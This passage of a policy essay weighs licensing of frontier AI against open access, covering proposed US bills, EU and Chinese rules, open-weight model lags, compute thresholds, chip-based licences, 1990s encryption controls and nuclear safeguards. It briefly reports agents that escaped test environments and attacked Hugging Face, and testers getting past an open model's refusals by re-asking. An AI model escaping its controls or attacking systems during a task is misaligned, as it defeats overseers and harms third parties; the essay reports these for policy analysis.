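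The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. An administration that disliked the law might therefore prolong the pause by failing to hire people, whereas neglecting a regulator usually weakens regulation. The Standard mentions no exception for repairs. Without one, a company that discovered a weakness in a released model could not retrain it to fix the problem.

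After the pause, a developer would submit its plans to the department before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could inspect models before release. Tom's Guide reported that it could also order a developer to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

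Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. The version they published on 3 September would have banned AGI as well. By 23 September, according to Common Dreams, the definition had become AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A developer could therefore hope to get approval for an AGI that only matched human performance.

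But the bill also bans systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell &amp; Moring, mentions other abilities, such as speeding up AI research and getting into secured systems without authorisation, although it treats them as part of the definition of superintelligence.

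Read broadly, the ban would cover a model that a hospital wants for finding its own security flaws, because a tool that can break into the hospital's systems with permission can usually do so without permission. The sponsors' September summary suggests a milder approach, in which the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. But removing the ability to break into systems would leave the hospital without the tool it wants.

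The penalties are deliberately close to those for weapons of mass destruction. The sponsors compared the 20-year maximum prison sentence with existing sentences for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prison terms apply to individuals who recklessly break certain provisions, and The Standard reports that other people could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says means forced dissolution.

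Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Their support is evidence that some people who know the technology well also fear it, though it doesn't show how common that view is at either company. Other advocates of regulation were more reserved. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

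Both bills are still in committee after the November elections and will expire with the old Congress in January 2027 unless they pass. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both houses. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor, wants the measures at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". But President Trump can veto a bill, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for safety legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

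### Weaker forms of control

Meanwhile, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill with a better chance of passing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters account of the talks among Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. In mid-September the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

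A power to block releases is weaker than a licence requirement, even if both allow the government to stop the same model. Under a licence requirement, the developer has to wait for officials to decide. With only a power to block, officials have to notice the problem, gather evidence and act before the release date. An understaffed agency will delay safe models if developers need a licence, and miss dangerous ones if it only has a power to block.

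Other American proposals are weaker still. S. 2938, a Senate bill of 2025, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Congress.wiki. Developers would have to cooperate with the tests but not pass them. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders-Casar figure. Its emergency power covers a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, Crowell & Moring notes, so it could have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the commerce secretary would first have had to learn what the agents were doing, and OpenAI itself found out late.

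| Proposal | Models covered | What the government could do | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At least 10²⁵ operations, adjusted yearly | Approve or refuse development and release | The project stays unlawful |
| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Block the release of an unsafe model | The developer can release it |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Suspend development, internal use or release in an emergency | The developer can continue |
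| S. 2938 | Advanced AI systems | Test models and fine developers that do not comply | A developer that has complied can release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Defined by yearly rules | Order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | The system keeps running |

The July breach seems to have helped all of these bills. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments.

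### Europe and China

The European Union regulates frontier models without requiring a general licence. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It can put the model on the market without waiting for the Commission's approval. The Commission can later demand information, order changes, restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

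Under this approach, developers do not have to wait for approval, and the Commission does not have to vouch for every model. It works well enough for a hosted model whose dangers emerge gradually. It protects poorly against a model that does irreversible damage in its first week, or one whose weights are already on thousands of computers when the Commission acts.

China's system is closer to a licence, although it is officially called filing, or registration. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithm. In practice, officials test the service before it can launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. A government can evidently process hundreds of applications while its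 AI industry keeps growing.

Much of the Chinese assessment, however, checks whether a model will express forbidden political opinions, and this may do little to detect dangerous abilities. The assessment also shows how easily officials can turn a safety licence into a control on speech, though American courts would limit such control. The rules exempt research and internal use that offers no service to the Chinese public, so a company could build a dangerous model in private without registering it. If OpenAI had been a Chinese company, its July test would probably not have needed to be registered.

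### Whether officials would know enough

The best engineers work for AI companies, which pay far more than governments do, so critics of licensing infer that officials would either approve models with little scrutiny or refuse those they did not understand. Drug regulation offers a partial answer, because the FDA does not have to discover drugs to judge them. It requires applicants to produce the evidence and charges application fees that fund many of its reviewers.

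For some dangers, the government knows more than the companies do. An AI company cannot easily check whether its model has worked out a secret of nuclear weapons design, because it is not allowed to know the secret. S. 2938 would put its testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Congress Docket, the programme would include classified tests and simulated attacks on the models' safeguards, with assessments by independent third parties where feasible. Developers would receive formal reports on the risks.

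An agency can also use outside experts. Representative Jay Obernolte's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* provides for "independent verification organizations", and the FRONTIER Act has a similar scheme. These organisations could pay competitive salaries and specialise in particular risks. But an inspector who needs the developers' business may be reluctant to fail them. The FAA has long let aircraft makers' own employees do part of its certification work, and investigators of the 737 MAX crashes criticised how much it had left to Boeing. An AI agency with too few experts of its own will have the same trouble judging whether its inspectors are doing a good job.

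Developers' knowledge has limits too. In July, OpenAI took days to trace the attack to its own agents, despite its advantages over an outside regulator. An official with modest technical skills could have insisted on closer monitoring without understanding the model better than OpenAI did.

### Standards that go out of date

The danger signs a legislature writes into a statute today may mean little in two years. Compute thresholds, for example, can become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. Critics also consider them arbitrary. SecurityWeek quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who asked in 2024 what would happen if a model above the American threshold of the time were the one needed to cure cancer. In an approval system, the developer would apply for permission and get it if the model were safe enough. Horowitz's question is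 a stronger objection to a pause, during which nobody can apply.

The 2026 bills provide for regular updates so that their definitions don't become outdated. The Sanders-Casar bill would adjust its threshold annually. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, would require the homeland security secretary to redefine the covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Annual updates are slower than Anthropic's changes to its access terms, but much faster than waiting for Congress to amend the law.

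Wheeler's solution was to regulate effects instead of designs. The FCC once had to certify Tickle Me Elmo, a giggling toy, because its electronics emitted a weak radio signal. The rule limited the signal and left the toy's design to the manufacturer, so it did not need rewriting for each new toy. An AI rule could likewise forbid releasing a model that gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, however its developer trained it. But testers have no instrument that can measure such help as easily as a radio signal. They would have to keep devising new tests as models improved, even if the law never changed.

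Licensing has an advantage over a general statute because the agency can attach new conditions to each approval. It can also make a licence expire, so that the developer has to meet the latest standard to renew it.

Updates to an approved model are harder to handle. The FAA approved the 737 MAX as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967, which allowed parts of the aircraft to meet older rules. AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes its aircraft, and a little extra training can remove a safeguard that the agency has tested. Requiring approval for every change would overwhelm the agency and delay urgent repairs, but if no change needed approval, the model in use could soon differ from the one the agency had approved. A licensing law therefore needs a rule for when a modified model counts as a new one, and Obernolte's draft already includes a definition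 of "material modification".

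## The case for open access, and whether a licence can hold

Licensing protects the public only if people without a licence cannot get access. Supporters of open access expect criminals and hostile states to get powerful AI anyway, while hospitals and researchers wait for permission.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued this in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was still the leading model. A malicious developer can train a model without a licence, so the government would have to find unlicensed training runs, probably by making data centres report customers who use a lot of computation. That is feasible while dangerous models are very expensive to train, but training gets cheaper. Training an image-recognition model to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated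 that Falcon, one of the best open models of the day, had cost less than $1 million. As costs fell, the government would have to monitor smaller customers in more countries, until too many people could afford to train a dangerous model for anyone to monitor them all.

They thought a licence would provide "a few years" of delay at most. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they estimate that the best models are a few months ahead of publicly available ones.

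The first step of this argument proves little, because criminals ignore every law. A government can enforce a rule that few people are able to break, and few organisations could train a frontier model in 2026. The falling cost of training is a more serious problem. A licence for any particular ability will eventually fail, because many more people will be able to afford to train a model that has it, although the newest models may stay expensive enough to license.

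### Power in a few hands

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, accepts that AI may become extremely powerful and thinks this makes licensing worse. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can make incapable of harm. A regulator that insisted on safe models would therefore push developers to hide the full model behind a limited service such as ChatGPT. Staff at the licensed companies could still study the full model, retrain it and use it to build the next one, so their lead over everyone else would grow. People who wanted power would try to steal the weights or get hired at these companies. Howard fears that the few groups with full access could become stronger than any state, and expects them to influence the licensing board.

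He would regulate how people use AI instead of how they develop it. A company that connected a model to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and sometimes pass a safety check, but nobody would need permission to train a model.

Howard's distinction between use and development depends on his claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is hard to reconcile with that claim, because the agents did the damage while OpenAI was testing them. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but a rule on use would then have to cover experiments inside the laboratory and would start to resemble the development licence he opposes.

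Open access also spreads power less evenly than he hoped. Anyone can download the weights of a large model, but running it at scale takes expensive chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the newest open-weight models cost more than $100 million each to train, so the public depends on a few rich companies to keep giving them away.

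### Tools for defenders

Defenders need to find a flaw before attackers do, and they are at a disadvantage if only attackers have a good tool for finding it. Fuzzers, which are programs that feed software large numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because software makers have deeper access to their own systems.

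Open weights also free defenders from dependence on suppliers, since no company or government can cut off a hospital that has its own copy of the model. Customers seem to value this independence. The headline of a July AFP report in Digital Journal, *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* (2026), linked the rising use of open models to American restrictions on closed ones.

Attackers value open access too. In October, the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, 2026). An attacker can adopt a new tool in an afternoon, while a hospital may need months to approve it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this, recalling that teenagers could knock leading shopping sites offline in the early years of the internet, before defences caught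 up. The fuzzer example suggests that defenders win in the end, but hospitals could suffer a few years of damaging attacks first.

### Hardening society instead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they would rather prepare for the spread of powerful AI than try to prevent it, an approach they call resilience. A government would fund research on risks, hire technical experts, set up early-warning systems and help defenders adopt AI. It would also cautiously encourage competition and open models.

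For software, this means paying people who report flaws, and testing the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids that cannot afford to do it themselves. For biological weapons, it means controlling the steps that come after getting instructions, since a terrorist also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A company that makes synthetic DNA can screen its orders whether or not the customer consulted an AI.

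Most of these measures are compatible with a licence. A government could pay for hospital security and also require developers to get permission. Only encouraging open models conflicts with licensing, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting those models does harm. If thousands of products run on the same few models, one weakness exposes them all, as happened with computer worms in the 2000s, when most people used Microsoft Windows. A country that relied on keeping models secret would also be poorly prepared if somebody stole one or found a much cheaper way to train them.

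They accept that if AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence, limiting it to a handful of developers might be necessary. They consider that danger speculative, because a developer would notice bad behaviour in less critical settings before trusting a system with important decisions. The July breach weakens this argument because it began in a test.

Resilience also requires money and competent government. A resilience programme can't help a small hospital, for example, unless Congress funds it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American policy on resilience has been underwhelming so far.

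### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and then ran longer simulated attacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag behind the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)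 has run similar comparisons.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What it measured | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
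| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |

The shortest estimates probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and suggested that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, so it lagged by more than the headline range on that test. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 only up to step 11 of 32, while Mythos Preview could finish the attack.

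AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later reported that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Those models probably predate Mythos, so open models may not have matched the April jump by the summer.

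On the other hand, open models are cheap to run and their refusals are easy to get past. AISI paid about $85 for one full attempt at the network attack with a Claude Opus model, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers usually got past the refusal by asking again. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore afford many more attempts.

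These lags show how quickly abilities spread when no law stops a developer from publishing a model's weights. A licence that limited publication could make the lags longer.

### How abilities get around a licence

Publication is the most direct route, because everyone receives a complete copy. An American licence could stop American companies from publishing, but it could not bind Z.ai or DeepSeek, which make the leading open models. Restricting them would require the Chinese government's help, which looks more plausible than it did in 2025. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list. It would prohibit the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Exporters had to register transfers immediately, before the rules were final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). *How China's proposed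 AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that the draft covers some of the most advanced AI models, although companies could still serve foreign customers online.

Some Chinese developers have already begun restricting their models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their models. So few companies release powerful open models that the American and Chinese governments could cut off most of the supply if both wanted to. That would make an American licence much stronger, but the licence would then depend on China continuing to enforce its own restrictions.

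Independent discovery is harder to stop, because the basic methods for building large models are public and an unlicensed developer can use them to reach the same ability. A government can intervene only by controlling the data centres or chips used for training.

A developer can also copy a model by distillation, which means sending a strong model many questions and training a weaker one on the answers. The copy lacks the original's weights but can gain much of its skill. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They did not prove it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Access licences help by keeping unlicensed rivals from querying a model, but a dishonest licensee could still collect its answers to train a copy.

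Finally, somebody can steal the weights, though a state licence could require the developer to guard them well.

### A threshold that stands still

The faster training becomes more efficient, the sooner a compute threshold goes out of date. If the computation needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes *C* operations to train now will take *C*/*r*ᵗ in *t* years. The table starts with a model that took 10²⁵ operations and cost a hypothetical $100 million to train. The last column also assumes that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year, which is Astral Codex Ten's figure.

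| Yearly fall in computation | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $5.4 million |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | $1.4 million |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² | $190,000 |

After two years, every version of the model would be well under a threshold of 10²⁵. A medium-sized company could afford to train it at the slowest rate, and many individuals could too at the fastest.

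The slowest rate has the best support. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. The higher rates in the table are assumptions for faster progress. A rate of 6 is just outside the interval, and 16 is far outside it. The older image-recognition figure that Narayanan and Kapoor cited works out at only about 1.7 a year.

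Some recent comparisons suggest that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability is falling faster. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 scored the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the estimated training computation. But one pair of models is weak evidence of a general rate. The scores are uncertain by several points, and DeepSeek may have been more efficient than Anthropic all along.

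The Sanders-Casar bill provides for yearly adjustment, which would reduce the problem without removing it. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, a developer just before the annual update could reach the original ability with a sixth of the permitted computation. Each update would also bring in more developers, many of them small, so the agency would have a growing number of applications to judge.

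A regulator would also have to decide whether to lower or raise the computation threshold over time. It would have to lower the threshold to keep licensing the same dangerous ability, but raise it to license only the newest models, so a single threshold could not do both. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the computation in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. At about that rate, a regulator licensing only the newest models would have to raise the threshold from 10²⁵ to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ in two years.

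The Sanders-Casar threshold of 10²⁵ operations would miss some strong models from the day it took effect. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. The model scores 148 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150, though Epoch's speculative estimate of the computation used to train GPT-5 is eleven times higher. China's draft export rules use other tests alongside computation, including whether a model ranks in the world's top ten. A ranking doesn't go out of date as training becomes more efficient, but nobody knows a model's rank until its developer has trained it. A sensible law would probably use computation to decide who must notify the government before training, and tests of ability to decide what happens afterwards.

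### Licences inside the chips

Supporters of licensing can answer that a government doesn't have to find every copy of a model if it can control the chips. A few companies dominate production of the specialised chips used for large AI training runs. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect very few devices.

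The chip itself could enforce the licence. In what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a high-performance chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. In one design, the regulator signs a digital permit for a particular chip and a set amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, counts its operations and stops when it reaches the limit, and the owner must then apply for another permit. The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection, and a smuggled chip would eventually stop working.

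This also weakens the argument that licensing leads to mass surveillance. Howard expected enforcement to have to reach home computers, because volunteers could link their gaming machines to train a large model. Astral Codex Ten replies that the largest successful distributed training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that it used specialised AI chips. It cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The essay compares chip registration to American controls on drugs such as Xanax. Those controls burden factories, pharmacies, doctors and patients, but they haven't turned the country into a police state.

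Chip licences still have serious gaps. Someone with physical possession of a chip may be able to tamper with it, and O'Gara and colleagues consider protection against well-funded attackers, including states, an unsolved problem. Manufacturers would need years to redesign their products, and chips they have already sold would keep working without a licence. A licence also limits how much computation a company does without necessarily revealing what it is for, so a regulator that wanted to know more would have to intrude on the company's secrets.

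Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models released no more than a year earlier. Chip controls can therefore make the next dangerous model harder to train, but they do little to stop people from running one whose weights are already public. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

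Plan A, a proposal for joint American and Chinese regulation, would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. The Astral Codex Ten essay defending the plan acknowledges that this would be a real loss of freedom. Plan A would instead require companies to publish their methods, so that other firms with enough chips could build comparable models.

### What a delay of months can buy

Even a licence that only delays wider access may be useful if defenders need just a few months. Suppose a company with licensed access finds a flaw in a hospital's records software in January, and the supplier issues a repair in March. If open models are six months behind, attackers can use one to find the same flaw in July. A hospital that installs the repair in April is protected against that attack, while one that waits for its October maintenance is exposed for three months.

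AISI describes the lag as a short window for defenders to prepare, much as Glasswing's partners did in theirs. Even Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

But the repair itself can help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, for six releases. The developers had published the fixes in the browser's code but had not yet sent them to users. In the hospital's case, attackers could study the March repair and work out the flaw with a weaker model than the one that found it, which would put the hospital at risk in March instead of July. So the head start most helps suppliers that can install repairs on their customers' machines quickly and automatically.

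A delay also helps less against threats that a software update can't fix, such as a new pathogen. A few months would then matter only if the government used them to tighten controls on materials or prepare treatments.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to stop software from spreading. At the start of the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Officials feared that police and intelligence agencies would be unable to read the messages of criminals and foreign governments. For much of the decade, companies could easily export only products with keys of up to about 40 bits. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all, and a French researcher broke one in about eight days in 1995. Americans could buy products with 128-bit keys, which nobody could break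 that way.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite the export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared in other countries. The government investigated him for years under the Arms Export Control Act, then dropped the case in 1996. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of an encryption algorithm, and foreign companies sold strong encryption of their own. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules for encryption source code violated the right to free speech. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000, before the rehearing took place.

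Kapoor and Narayanan treat this as a warning, since encryption went on to make online shopping and banking possible. The weak keys also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

The precedent fits published weights well. Like PGP, they are files that anyone can copy across a border, and a government can't get them back by prosecuting the publisher. But it is a poor guide to the training of frontier models, which takes a great many scarce chips that a government can count, whereas one programmer could write PGP at home and the algorithm fitted on a T-shirt. The controls also had some effect while they lasted, keeping encryption weak for years in ordinary software sold abroad.

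The two technologies also differ in what happens when control fails. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, so its spread was good for most people. A model that breaks into computers can protect its user or attack somebody else, so the good outcome with encryption in the 1990s is little reason to expect the same if such models spread.

American courts might still block a requirement to get a licence before publishing weights, as the appeals court tried to do for source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

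## How nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are controlled

Most controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons restrict something physical, such as uranium, an ingredient of nerve gas or a flask of bacteria, whereas the encryption rules tried to stop people from copying a file. Some of these weapons controls have lasted for more than half a century. The controls differ a good deal, mainly because the three kinds of weapon need different materials.

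### The nuclear bottleneck

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb requires. A country has to mine and process the ore, then enrich it, usually in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, until that share is far higher. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and the country then has to separate it from the spent fuel, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains. Both routes require large plants and specialised equipment, which other governments can look for.

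Designing a nuclear bomb is much less of an obstacle than getting the uranium or plutonium needed to build it. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from published sources. They had a credible design within about three years.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States first proposed an international monopoly over the materials for nuclear weapons. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, recommended a world authority that would own everything needed to make bombs. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the idea came largely from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and it relied less on inspection than on having the authority do the dangerous work itself.

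Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and could "control, inspect, and license" all other atomic work. A university that wanted a research reactor would need only a licence. Running a dangerous project without one would be an international crime.

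Ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. If only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium, inspectors who found somebody else doing it would not have to work out what the uranium was for. Baruch also wanted the authority to have the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to detect a secret programme. He admitted that a country might still produce a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the authority's plants.

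The negotiators could not agree on whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and discussing enforcement afterwards. He also rejected Baruch's demand that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin later approved a proposal for permanent inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

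The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The plan then needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could block, and it had failed by early 1947.

More flexible American diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, the 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. Time reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with Washington's rigid approach, but Stalin had already begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, the Soviet negotiator Andrei Gromyko concluded that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". He also thought Stalin knew that President Truman would not give up America's. An international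 licensing authority needed the consent of both countries, and neither trusted the other enough to make the first concession.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, has no world licensing authority. Its text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Every other member promises not to acquire the weapons and accepts inspections to verify this.

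The other members get two things in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all members to sharing equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. Article VI commits all members to negotiating in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made the treaty attractive to countries that wanted nuclear power, but it also lets a country do most of the work of making a bomb legally, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Article X then lets the country leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

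A country's own government decides who may build a reactor or an enrichment plant there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what happens to nuclear material but does not license anyone to have it.

### How the inspectors count

Each government tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and how its plants are laid out. Inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. If the measurements don't match the records, the government has to explain the difference.

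The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming the country had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
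|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran (IAEA, 2025). A country that took uranium metal just after an inspection could therefore finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the agency expected to notice.

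Critics also think the IAEA's significant quantities are too large. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, reports that the US Department of Energy assumes 4 kg of plutonium is enough for a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* proposed cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. But Moore estimates that even halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, and the agency is already short of money.

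Measurement error also limits what inspectors can detect. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten times the "significant quantity" that could be enough for one bomb. Inspectors therefore need cameras and seals as well as measurements.

The nuclear inspection system is large and mostly routine. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. It said it drew conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and that the other 15 had older agreements that gave it too little access to do so.

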